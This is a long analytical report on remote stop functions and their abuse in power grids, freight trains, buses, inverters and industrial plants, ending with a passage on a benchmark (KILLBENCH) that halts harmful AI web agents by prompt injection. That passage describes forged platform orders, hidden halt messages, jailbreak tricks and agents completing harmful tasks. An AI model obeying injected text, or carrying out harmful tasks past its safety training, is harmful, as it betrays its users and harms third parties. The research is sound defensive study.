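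Albert Moser, a professor who studies power grids at RWTH Aachen University, told *Der Spiegel* that an attack of this magnitude could cause the first Europe-wide blackout. He took the size of the attack as given, but EFR disputes it. EFR's denial does not cover an attacker who takes over the company's own transmitters.

### A replacement that checks the sender but not the time

EFR warned its customers to stop using the receivers in very large plants. The long-term fix is Germany's new smart-meter gateway, which carries encrypted commands. Its compulsory rollout began in January 2025 and should take about seven years, but the schedule leaves the largest plants until 2028 or later. Positive Security wants regulators to put these plants first. There are only a few hundred of them, and the firm estimates that converting them would solve 80 per cent of the problem.

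The smart meter rollout has been slow. By May 2026, according to Ben (2026), in *Smart Meter*, the regulator had opened 77 proceedings against companies for neglecting their duty to install the meters. *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026) reports that by the end of June, companies had fitted smart meters at 26.1 per cent of the connections that must have one. That figure overstates how far the new system has replaced ripple control, because a solar plant also needs a control device and a successful test before the grid operator can reduce its output through the gateway. Hamburg finished moving its street lights to radio ripple control, as a "future-proof" system, only in 2024.

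The new gateways have their own weakness, which Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) describe in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*. An attacker on the network between the grid operator and the gateway can't read or change a command but can hold it back and deliver it later, and the equipment will still carry it out. Some permitted settings could in theory allow a delay of up to about 48 hours. The team confirmed the weakness on real hardware in a laboratory.

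An attacker who holds back an order to reduce output causes a failure to stop. If the same order arrives a day later, when the grid needs the power, it causes a hostile stop. Authentication proves who issued a command, but not that the command is still current.

Stoll and colleagues projected that an attacker who delayed commands to several hundred thousand devices could disturb the grid enough to make it disconnect customers. The attacker would have to learn how each product and configuration behaves, and the team is unsure how much knowledge of one would apply to others. Manufacturers can fix some of the equipment by making it reject old commands. The rest needs an extension to the encryption protocol, and the team has proposed one.

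### The brake command on American freight trains

American freight trains carry a radio unit on the last car. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* explains that this unit sends data to a matching one in the locomotive. The driver can also use the link to order the rear unit to apply the brakes. This is important in an emergency because a blockage in the air pipe that runs along the train can keep the locomotive's own brake signal from reaching the cars behind the blockage.

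In July 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the remote link between the head and end of a train has weak authentication. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could send false brake commands that stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The rear unit checks each message only with a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents. A checksum can detect messages garbled by interference, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the rule can calculate the right number for a false message.

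The researchers Neil Smith and Eric Reuter reported the flaw, which affects every version of the protocol. The manufacturers Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics have confirmed it in ten of their products. The advisory describes no demonstration on a moving train, so the sudden stop and the brake failure are inferences from how the equipment works. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw. It classed the flaw as "not exploitable remotely", presumably meaning that an attacker has to be within radio range and can't exploit it over the internet.

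The railways had years to act. Smith first reported the problem to the government in 2012 and took it up again in 2024, according to Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, an automated news summary that is a weak source for the dates. CISA reserved an official number for the flaw in February 2025, more than four months before the advisory, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025). The industry had known for 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's headline.

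CISA reports that the Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols, and that its standards committees are looking for ways to reduce the risk in the meantime. According to Particle.news, the association declined to patch the old system and plans to introduce the replacement by 2027. Siemens told its customers that the flaw is in the protocol, that no software fix is planned and that it has no countermeasure for its own products. CISA's general advice about firewalls and private networks does little to protect a command sent by radio.

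Refusing a patch can be defensible because a partial one could be dangerous. Equipment from several manufacturers has to work together. If a railway set its rear units to accept only authenticated commands before it had updated every locomotive, some units would ignore a genuine emergency command. This is a good reason to change the whole system at once, but it hardly justifies taking more than a decade to do so.

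### The maker's connection to Oslo's buses

The update connection in an electric bus may serve as a stop function, though nobody designed it as one. In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, describes examining two buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. A Newsday photograph shows the Yutong bus during a test in August 2025, and Ruter published the results that autumn.

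Yutong can send software updates to its bus and read diagnostic data over the mobile network. The connection reaches the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus can't receive updates over the air. Ruter also looked into fears of spying and found that the buses' cameras had no internet connection.

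Ruter established what the connection reaches but did not report that anyone had stopped a bus through it. Some coverage was less careful, such as Fortune (2025), which wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". The comparison is also weak evidence about Chinese and European buses in general, because the Dutch bus was older and remote updates are a feature of newer vehicles.

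Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the battery and power system. Both statements could be partly true if Yutong's current updates don't affect those systems but the connection would allow updates that do. The operator's approval protects the bus only if Yutong can't bypass it, for example by changing the software that handles approval.

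Ruter found that it could easily isolate the bus without Yutong's agreement, because the bus has a single connection to the outside world and its systems are only loosely linked. Ruter is also adding a delay so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A change will then effectively require both Yutong to send it and Ruter to let it through, a 2-of-2 rule. The drawback is that urgent security fixes will be delayed too.

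Ruter is also writing stricter security requirements into future purchases and has asked the Norwegian authorities for national rules. It wants these in place before the next generation of buses arrives, whose systems will be more closely integrated and harder to isolate.

### Why the old commands had no authentication

The designers of the train brakes and the ripple receivers protected them against noise and breakdown but not against a hostile sender. The brake designers probably left out this protection because they feared a missed stop most. A rear unit that requires a key will reject commands from a driver whose key is missing or out of date, and the train may then run away. The designers could reasonably have thought this more likely than sabotage, especially when forging a radio command took specialised equipment.

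For ripple control, the better-documented reason is cost. Radio was a cheap substitute for sending signals along the wires, and customers would not pay for the encrypted version when EFR offered it. A grid operator that buys better receivers bears the whole cost, but a blackout would harm people across Europe, most of whom are not its customers. EFR belongs to three energy companies, so the industry that declined the encrypted version also owned the firm selling it. Regulation is the usual answer to such problems, and Germany's compulsory rollout is a late example.

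In the model of voting channels, q is the chance that an attacker can use a channel. Without authentication, q is close to 1 for anybody within range. The system is then protected by the effort of getting within range and by how few people want to attack it. These defences can fail suddenly, as they did in Poland in 2023, when somebody stopped trains by radio.

Authentication would not protect the bus, because Yutong is entitled to send updates and its commands would be genuine. The risk is that the company misuses its access, that a government forces it to, or that an attacker gets in through its systems. Solar inverters with remote updates raise the same concern. Owners can reduce the risk by limiting what the supplier's connection can reach, or by requiring their own consent to each command, enforced on equipment the supplier doesn't control.

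### How likely an attack is and how far it would spread

Security tests provide almost no evidence of how often attacks will happen. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025) reproduces CISA's rating of the train flaw, which lists the technical impact as "total" and the known exploitation as "none". The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a forged stop can look like a breakdown. People can also suspect an attack when the cause is a technical defect, as happened in 2024 when several towns in Hesse lost their radio-controlled street lighting.

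A test on one device also can't show how an attack would affect thousands. A person who forges a brake command has to be near the train, so stopping a hundred trains in different places would take many people or a lot of travel. CISA therefore rated the attack as not automatable. With ripple control, one transmitter can reach every receiver in its area, and EFR's transmitters reach several countries. Yutong could presumably send the same update to all its connected buses, though Ruter examined only one of them and other models may be built differently.

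These differences matter more to an owner than the severity scores do. A railway can tolerate an occasional false stop, as it does when someone maliciously pulls the passenger alarm, unless the stop derails the train or damages its brakes. A grid might fail if it lost a few thousand solar and wind plants at once, even if each plant is unimportant individually.

### Slow replacement and faster flaw-finding

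The time needed for a remedy depends mainly on how many organisations have to change their equipment together.

| System | First report of the weakness | Publication or advisory | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple control | 2013 | December 2024 | New gateways, nearly complete about 2032 |
| Freight train brakes | 2012 | July 2025 | New protocol, planned by 2027 |
| Oslo's Yutong buses | 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Isolation and delayed updates, begun in 2025 |

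The German replacement will finish about 19 years after the first report, if it keeps to its schedule, and the American one about 15 years after. Ruter started within months because it could put a barrier in front of its own buses without replacing them. Installers must visit the German ripple-controlled plants one by one, and American railways must agree on a common protocol before any of them can buy the equipment.

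AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were mostly in software that its makers can update over the internet. Owners of old radio equipment often can't update it this way, so finding flaws faster helps attackers more than it helps the owners.

People had already reported the flaws in the receivers and the train brakes by 2013, however, long before AI could have helped to find them. AI could still let less skilled people exploit them. Positive Security describes a long struggle with undocumented commands and obscure chips, including one that its analysis software did not support. A current AI model could probably do much of that work, but an attacker would still need a network of transmitters or somebody beside a railway line. In the decision rule, AI raises the number of attempts (h) but hardly changes the chance that an attempt within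 range succeeds, which is already close to 1.

AI could make more difference to newer systems. The main obstacle to a large delay attack on the German gateways is learning how each product behaves, and AI models can speed up that analysis. For buses, the obvious target is the software that distributes updates. Ruter says experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since dealt with them. One such flaw might give an outsider the manufacturer's access to many fleets, although the provider can also correct it for all of them at once.

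No one has measured how much AI raises the yearly chance of an attack on equipment like this, but an example with invented figures shows why the speed of replacement matters. If the chance of a serious attack on the ripple receivers were 1 per cent a year, the total over the five years from the start of 2027 to the end of the German rollout would be about 5 per cent. If AI tripled the yearly chance, the total would be about 14 per cent. Finishing the replacement in three years instead of five would then cut it to about 9 per cent, reversing more than half of the increase.

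## Incidents in which stop functions were triggered or blocked

In August 1980, a freight train set off without permission near the Polish village of Otłoczyn, towards an oncoming passenger train. The dispatchers knew the trains would collide but had no way to stop them, and 67 people died. Poland's railways then adopted radio-stop, an emergency radio signal that halts trains. Outsiders have sent false radio-stop signals for years, though nobody is known to have exploited a similar weakness in American train brakes.

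### False radio stops on Polish trains

Late on 25 August 2023, somebody near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, repeatedly sent the railway's emergency stop signal while the Russian national anthem played over its radios. More than 20 trains stopped at about 11.30 p.m., and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Other regions also had false signals, and Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. A railway spokesman quoted in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* said that a further round stopped 25 trains for an average of seven minutes and put no passengers in danger.

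Many people suspected Russia. One senior official said he had no doubt that Russia was behind the stops, but the deputy coordinator of Poland's secret services said he had no information that it was. The police in Białystok arrested one of their own officers, aged 29, and a 24-year-old acquaintance. A court ordered both men held for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). The false signals continued after the arrests, so other people must also have been sending them.

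Such signals were common long before the war in Ukraine. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in a Polish rail magazine, gives the rail regulator's yearly counts of unauthorised signals, which range from 482 in 2022 to 709 in 2019. The regulator lists them under hooliganism, along with throwing stones at trains. In its report for 2018, it said that some of the senders were thieves who stopped freight trains to steal fuel and aggregates such as gravel.

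The same article cites rare evidence on whether a badly protected stop function is worth having. Poland's state auditors found that between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017, radio-stop prevented 58 railway accidents, while the network operator recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, or about 32 false stops for each accident prevented. By the decision rule for stop functions, radio-stop was worth having if an average accident would have done more than 32 times as much harm as an average false stop. If a false stop delays a few trains by several minutes, almost any collision would do that much harm. Radio-stop would probably still have been worth having if only one in ten of the 58 accidents would really have happened.

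This calculation assumes that false stops are harmless, a point on which Polish authorities disagree. The head of the network operator, Ireneusz Merchel, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that dispatchers check each signal with the driver and the trains move on within minutes. But in April 2025 Poland's internal security agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. Several agencies had worked for months to catch him. ABW said he had risked a large-scale disaster, though it did not explain how stopping a train on a bridge would cause one.

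After the 2023 stops, the operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, sped up the replacement of analogue radios with digital ones. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, Merchel put the total cost at about 200 million zloty, most of it for the train companies, which later still had 42 per cent of their devices to replace. The operator is also introducing GSM-R, a digital railway network that it says greatly reduces the risk of false alarms. An authenticated signal would keep nearly all of the safety benefit, so the auditors' figures don't justify keeping the old one.

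### The attack on Polish energy plants

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. At the farms, they damaged the equipment that connects each site to the grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team.

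Grid operators use these connections partly to reduce a plant's output, so the attackers had blocked a stop function. Operators were unlikely to need it on a cold December morning, but losing control of enough plants could be dangerous on a sunny holiday, when factories are shut and solar output is high. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which automatically disconnect equipment when they detect an electrical fault.

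CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. It found that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

At the smaller of the two heat plants, which supplies about 50,000 residents, the attackers halted the controllers for the steam turbine and water treatment, then set new passwords so that the staff couldn't restart them. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the staff restored the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, starting at about 7.30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

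Anderson and Fuloria had feared the same combination for electricity meters. The combination failed at the heat plant because the staff had only a few controllers to repair and could reach them in person.

The attackers reached the heat plant through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to control a wind farm. Grid operators in Poland communicate with many energy sites over such networks, which are closed to the public and which the industry regarded as safe. The attackers broke into the wind farm, found its connection to the network and used it to reach a device at the plant that still had its factory password. The two sites had no other connection, but the network let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that this setting was common in Poland and believes it is common abroad. It recommends isolating the devices from one another, which would leave the operator's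 control intact.

At the larger plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to destroy the data on the company's computers, but security software blocked them. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's published findings don't establish whether destroying the data would have cut off the heat. In July 2026 the attacks on the farms and the larger plant were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service. CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

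### Inverters and harvesters with remote locks

When a supplier uses its own stop function, the command is genuine, and whether it is hostile depends on whose interests it serves.

In November 2024, solar inverters in some American homes stopped working and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Solar panels are useless without an inverter, which converts their current into the kind that homes and the grid use. The inverters came from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer that also makes hardware for the American brand Sol-Ark.

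Deye denied controlling the devices remotely. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its contracts forbid distributors from selling inverters in the United States that lack American safety certification. Each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised, and according to Deye the message appeared automatically when this check failed. Deye said that only "a few" inverters were affected, all in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that inverters were also affected outside the United States, and that those without an internet connection kept working.

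If the blog is right about the offline inverters, the check probably depended on something Deye sent or withheld over the internet. Deye's denial could then be literally true, since no employee needed to switch off each device by hand. But whoever decides which inverters count as authorised can still stop them. An attacker who broke into the part of Deye's systems that controls authorisation might be able to stop certified inverters in other countries.

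The owners had few ways to get their power back. Deye advised them to contact their seller or Deye itself for approval, but also said it could not support affected devices because it does not sell in the United States. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered to sell the households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

A similar lock helped a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, after Russian troops took 27 pieces of its farm machinery, worth nearly 5 million dollars, in the spring of 2022. CNN reported that some of it went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves found they couldn't start the harvesters because the dealer had locked them remotely. The machines' satellite positioning also showed where they were. CNN based its account on a contact it did not name for safety reasons, who said the thieves were looking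 for specialists to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

The lock stopped the soldiers from using the harvesters they had stolen, but the dealer did not get them back. Ukrainian farmers who depend on such machines have to trust everyone who can lock them not to misuse that power, including at harvest time. An attacker who took over the supplier's system could immobilise far more machines than the soldiers stole.

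### The dispute over Chinese inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. Utilities usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, and the undocumented devices could bypass those firewalls. The story relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US Department of Energy said that such functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know about them.

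The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". This criticism seems fair. An extra radio might be a spare part or an undocumented maintenance feature, and the story did not report that anyone had used one to switch off an inverter. A hostile stop also would not require a secret radio, because manufacturers already have open connections to inverters for updates and maintenance.

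According to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), there is no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. A handful of Chinese manufacturers have supplied the inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. Christoph Podewils heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents companies that would gain from restrictions on their Chinese competitors. He told DW that controlling about 10 gigawatts, less than 5 per cent of the Chinese total, would be enough to cause major disruption.

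Reuters' experts gave a much lower estimate, 3 to 4 gigawatts. This is probably too low for a single switch-off, since the European grid withstood a sudden loss of that size in Poland in 2021 and Bräunlein and Melette estimated 18 gigawatts. An attacker who could also change the inverters' settings, or switch them on and off repeatedly, might need less. Even 18 gigawatts is a small share of the Chinese-supplied capacity, although solar plants reach full output only in strong sunshine.

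In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to bar Chinese companies from remote access to the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts. LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024) reports that the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size. Owners may keep their Chinese equipment but must add safeguards. pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024) explains that Chinese manufacturers may no longer turn devices on or off remotely. The rules took effect for new projects in May 2025, and owners of existing plants had until May 2026 to comply.

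In May 2026 the European Commission confirmed that the EU funds it manages directly may no longer pay for Chinese inverters. Member states can still buy them with their own money, and existing ones can stay in operation.

The United States has gone further with new equipment. On 28 July 2026 its communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made inverters to a list of products that can't be authorised for sale. It cited a finding by national security officials that foreign firms could use the devices' remote connections to turn them off. Three weeks later the FCC narrowed the rule to inverters that can both feed the grid and communicate remotely, after the defence department advised that an off-grid inverter's failure has only local effects. The FCC also allows inverters it had already authorised to receive software updates that protect consumers, so their update connections stay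 open.

Lithuania's approach seems better aimed at hostile shutdowns because it restricts who can reach the stop function, whereas the American rule mostly depends on where an inverter is made. A domestic inverter with a poorly protected connection remains legal in the United States, and millions of foreign ones remain in use. Lithuania's rule does not cover home systems, which are far below its 100-kilowatt threshold. Ten thousand homes with 10 kilowatts each have as much capacity as a large solar park, and their owners are less likely to run a firewall.

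### False hazards in a refinery and on the street

The makers of Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant, wanted to control the plant's safety equipment but twice caused shutdowns by mistake. In June 2017 a safety controller stopped part of the plant, and engineers took this for an equipment fault. A larger shutdown followed in August. The security company FireEye concluded that the attackers' code had failed a check between the processors in the safety controllers, which then put the plant into its safe state as designed.

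In March 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, of taking part in the attack. Prosecutors say the malware was meant to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. No court has tried the case.

The plant lost some production in the two shutdowns. A blocked trip could have been far worse, because the controllers are meant to prevent explosions and leaks of poisonous gas. With the trips disabled, the attackers could have created a hazard through the ordinary control system, or waited for one to occur. Triton also shows a benefit of a failsafe that trips too easily, since the attack was exposed by the kind of spurious stops that plant managers dislike.

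A physical key switch on the controllers might have prevented the attack at the Saudi plant. The switch can block changes to the controllers' programs, but it had been left in the programming position. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advised customers to keep the switch locked except during maintenance. Engineers find the programming position convenient because they can make changes without walking to the cabinet, but it also lets an attacker who gets into the network make changes.

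Protesters in San Francisco triggered a much simpler failsafe in July 2023. Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to robotaxis, found that Waymo and Cruise cars would stay where they were if a traffic cone was placed on the bonnet. This was a sensible precaution, because a car with an unexpected object attached to it shouldn't drive off. The group posted videos and invited others to join in. The protesters needed no password or technical skill, so stronger authentication would not have helped the companies.

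Each cone stopped one car until somebody removed it, so the protest was mainly a nuisance for the companies. Its effect on other people depended on where the car stood. The city's fire department had already complained that stalled robotaxis blocked its vehicles, and the protesters made the same argument against the cars. California's regulator nevertheless voted in August to let both companies expand their paid services.

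The companies could have programmed the cars to ignore cones, but a car that ignores objects on its bonnet might also ignore a person there. Sending staff to remove the cones was safer, and affordable as long as there were few protesters. Blocking a whole city would take either many cones or a false hazard that every car detects at once.

### Colonial Pipeline's own decision to stop

Colonial Pipeline's 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and New Jersey carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast in 2021. Early on 7 May that year, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told a Senate committee that staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5.55 a.m. and finished within 15 minutes. DarkSide, the criminal group responsible, had not touched the pipeline's controls. It had got in through an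 old remote-access account protected only by a password.

Blount testified that the company stopped pumping to keep the malware from spreading to the equipment that runs the pipeline. CNN's sources said it stopped because the billing system was down and the company was worried about how to charge its customers. Under either explanation, the proper authority gave the order, and the attackers caused it without needing access to the stop function.

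The pipeline stayed shut for five days. Thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The company paid a ransom of about 4.4 million dollars, and the Justice Department later recovered about half of it.

Colonial's decision to shut down at six in the morning was reasonable, because nobody knew how far the attackers had got. Taking five days to restart is harder to defend. Colonial had a fast, wide-reaching stop function but was poorly prepared to undo its effects. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety agency proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, alleging that Colonial had not planned properly for running its system manually and that this had made the national disruption worse.

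Within weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to the government. Later orders required them to separate their business networks from their control systems so that they could keep pumping if one was compromised. This separation makes it harder for attackers to prompt a company into shutting down its own pipeline, because a manager who knows that the attackers can't reach the pumps has less reason to turn the pumps off.

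### A worm that a defender could stop

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Europol estimated that it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

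Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. If it got an answer, it shut down. The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it that afternoon for about ten dollars to track the infection. New copies of the worm then got an answer and stopped. The worm's creators may have meant the check to detect researchers' test computers, which often answer requests to any address.

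The worm's stop function had no authentication, worked worldwide, and was cheap enough for anyone to use. These qualities would be terrible in a power grid, but here they benefited nearly everyone, because the people with a right to control the computers wanted the worm to stop. A badly protected failsafe in a harmful system can therefore help the public, although the public cannot count on criminals to repeat the mistake.

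Hutchins and colleagues then had to keep the address working. Within days, other people used networks of hijacked devices to launch denial-of-service attacks on it, Wired reported. If the address had stopped answering, infected computers could have started encrypting files again, but the defenders kept it online. Some organisations accidentally blocked the stop function because their security filters treated the address as malicious. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to let the traffic through.

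WannaCry checked a web address each time it ran and stopped only if the address answered, so someone had to keep the address online indefinitely. New versions of the worm without this check soon appeared. Installing Microsoft's patch for the flaw through which WannaCry spread was a more lasting remedy.

### How long the stops lasted

Most of these stops ended quickly when somebody on the spot could undo them. Those that depended on a distant company lasted longer.

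| Incident | Duration of the stop | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish trains, 2023 | Minutes, or up to about two and a half hours near Szczecin | Dispatchers checked with drivers |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Short outage | Staff reset the controllers on site |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2023 | Until someone reached the car | Removing the cone |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Five days | The company restarted its own system |
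| Deye inverters, 2024 | Uncertain | Approval from the maker, or a new inverter |
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | No known restart | Only the dealer could properly unlock them |

The reason for the stop also matters. Colonial's staff had full control of their pumps but did not yet trust their network. Still, the comparison suggests owners should give as much attention to restarting a system as to protecting the stop command. An attacker gains little from stopping most systems if local staff can restart them within an hour, though an hour is too long for a ventilator or an air defence battery.

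These are a few well-known cases, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how often stops are brief. The Polish railway figures cover many more stops, most of which seem to have been short. But they come from one kind of system, in which stopping is usually the safe thing to do.

### What the incident record leaves out

People easily notice that a machine has stopped, but they often misjudge why. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant blamed contractors doing maintenance there and reported the outage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Engineers at the Saudi plant also didn't realize that an attack had caused the first Triton shutdown. If the Polish plant had been attacked on a day without other attacks, and the attackers in Saudi Arabia had stopped after one mistake, both events might still be considered ordinary breakdowns.

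Repairs can also destroy evidence. The heat plant's staff shortened the outage by resetting the controllers, but this erased the logs. The attackers wiped other devices along their route, and investigators could reconstruct that route only because one router kept its records through a reset. The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which goes beyond what the EU's cybersecurity law requires, according to The Record.

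Polish rail accident investigators counted 706 uses of radio-stop in 2021 and could not identify the sender in 460 of them, or 65 per cent. The unidentified senders could include saboteurs, thieves, bored teenagers and railway workers who did not admit sending the signal. The rail regulator counted 557 unauthorised signals in the same year, so the two official bodies disagree about the total.

Successful legitimate stops are even easier to miss, because lists of accidents omit them. When a dispatcher halts two trains before they collide, the passengers experience only a delay. The auditors' count of 58 prevented accidents supports keeping radio-stop in Poland, whereas the 1,873 unauthorised signals alone would suggest abolishing it. Few other industries publish a count of prevented accidents.

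Attacks that block a stop function may stay hidden longer than attacks that trigger one. The makers of the Triton malware meant to disable a safety system, and nobody knows how many such systems attackers have disabled without yet causing an accident.

The outcomes may also have been mild because the attackers so far, such as a man with a radio in Wrocław and a protester with a cone, had limited means and aims. A hostile state that could switch off a neighbour's inverters would have good reason to wait for a war, because using the ability once would prompt the neighbour to remove it. The lack of a known attack through European inverters is therefore only slightly reassuring. If the chance of an attack were 10 per cent each year, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years.

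## Experiments on halting AI systems through their inputs

The brake unit on a train accepts a few fixed commands, so an engineer can add a check on who sent them. A language model has no separate input for commands. Its owner's instructions, its user's request and the web page it is reading all arrive as text, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. Anyone who can write something the model will read can therefore try a prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

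Attackers usually use prompt injection to misdirect AI agents, such as by making them leak private data. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Sechan Lee and two colleagues at POSTECH, a South Korean university, asked whether defenders could use it to halt agents that are doing harm. They call this an external AI kill switch, which stops an agent's current task using only signals in its surroundings, such as text on a page. An internal kill switch changes the model, its instructions or the software around it, which requires privileged access that a website owner dealing with a stranger's agent doesn't have.

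### How well halt messages worked

The team's benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives agents 550 harmful requests to carry out on seven test websites. The requests cover eight kinds of harm, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning sites for weaknesses. Each request uses one of ten known tricks for getting a model past its safety training. The team put a halt message on the second page of each run and recorded whether the agent stopped at once, stopped partway through the task or carried on to the end.

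They compared four messages: an order forged to look as if it came from the agent's own platform, a legal notice barring automated visitors, a message that an automated search had found effective, and a string of optimised gibberish. The gibberish halted only 3.7 per cent of runs on average. The table gives the percentage of agents that stopped at once after reaching each of the other three messages.

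| Agent | Model | Forged order | Legal notice | Learned message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.2 | 97 | 73 | 83 |
| Ordinary | Grok-4.3 | 89 | 28 | 74 |
| Ordinary | Qwen3.6 | 45 | 14 | 48 |
| Ordinary | Gemma 4 | 20 | 3 | 22 |
| Also sees images of the page | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 37 | 91 |
| Also sees images of the page | Grok-4.3 | 98 | 64 | 98 |
| Also sees images of the page | Qwen3.6 | 76 | 32 | 65 |
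| Also sees images of the page | Gemma 4 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Told to ignore halt messages | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Told to ignore halt messages | Grok-4.3 | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Told to ignore halt messages | Qwen3.6 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Told to ignore halt messages | Gemma 4 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |
| Safety training removed | Qwen3.5 variant | 36 | under 1 | 39 |

A halt message can work, but its success depends heavily on the model and on the owner's instructions to the agent. Someone who sends out a malicious agent can easily tell it to ignore halt messages. Removing the safety training made the legal notice useless, presumably because a statute has little effect on a model that isn't trained to respect the law. More than a third of the agents without safety training still obeyed the forged order.

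These rates are upper limits, because the team made sure that every agent that reached the second page received the message. Outside the test, an agent might never open the right page, or might cut the message out when it shortens the page. The benchmark also covers only web agents and measures whether they stopped, not how much harm this prevented.

Each figure comes from a single set of runs, and one comparison suggests that the figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5.2 completed 37.8 per cent of the harmful tasks with no halt message and more than half with the gibberish on the page, although the gibberish is very unlikely to have caused the increase.

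### The same messages stop useful agents

The team also gave 250 legitimate tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2. Without a halt message, the agents completed 78.7 per cent of them. The forged order reduced this to 0.8 per cent and the legal notice to 1.6 per cent. With the learned message, which is meant to persuade a model that its task is illegitimate, they completed 22 per cent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* concludes that the forged order and the legal notice amount to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its rightful users.

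An attacker could therefore copy a defender's halt message and use it against useful agents. For example, a seller might hide one in a product review to stop shopping agents from recommending a competitor. A model that obeys such messages is as poorly protected as the American train brakes, except that the attacker doesn't have to get within radio range and only has to put text where the agent will read it.

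The messages also stopped the wrong agents more often. The forged order kept honest GPT-5.2 agents from finishing almost any task, but it halted only a fifth of the malicious agents whose owner had prepared them for it with an instruction. Honest owners have good reason to give their agents the same instruction. If they all did, the external kill switch would lose most of its power over both useful and malicious agents.

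The POSTECH team suggests that website owners could limit the damage by putting halt messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would spare agents that are only comparing prices, but an attacker could still put a message on any page that accepts comments.

### Documents that make a system refuse

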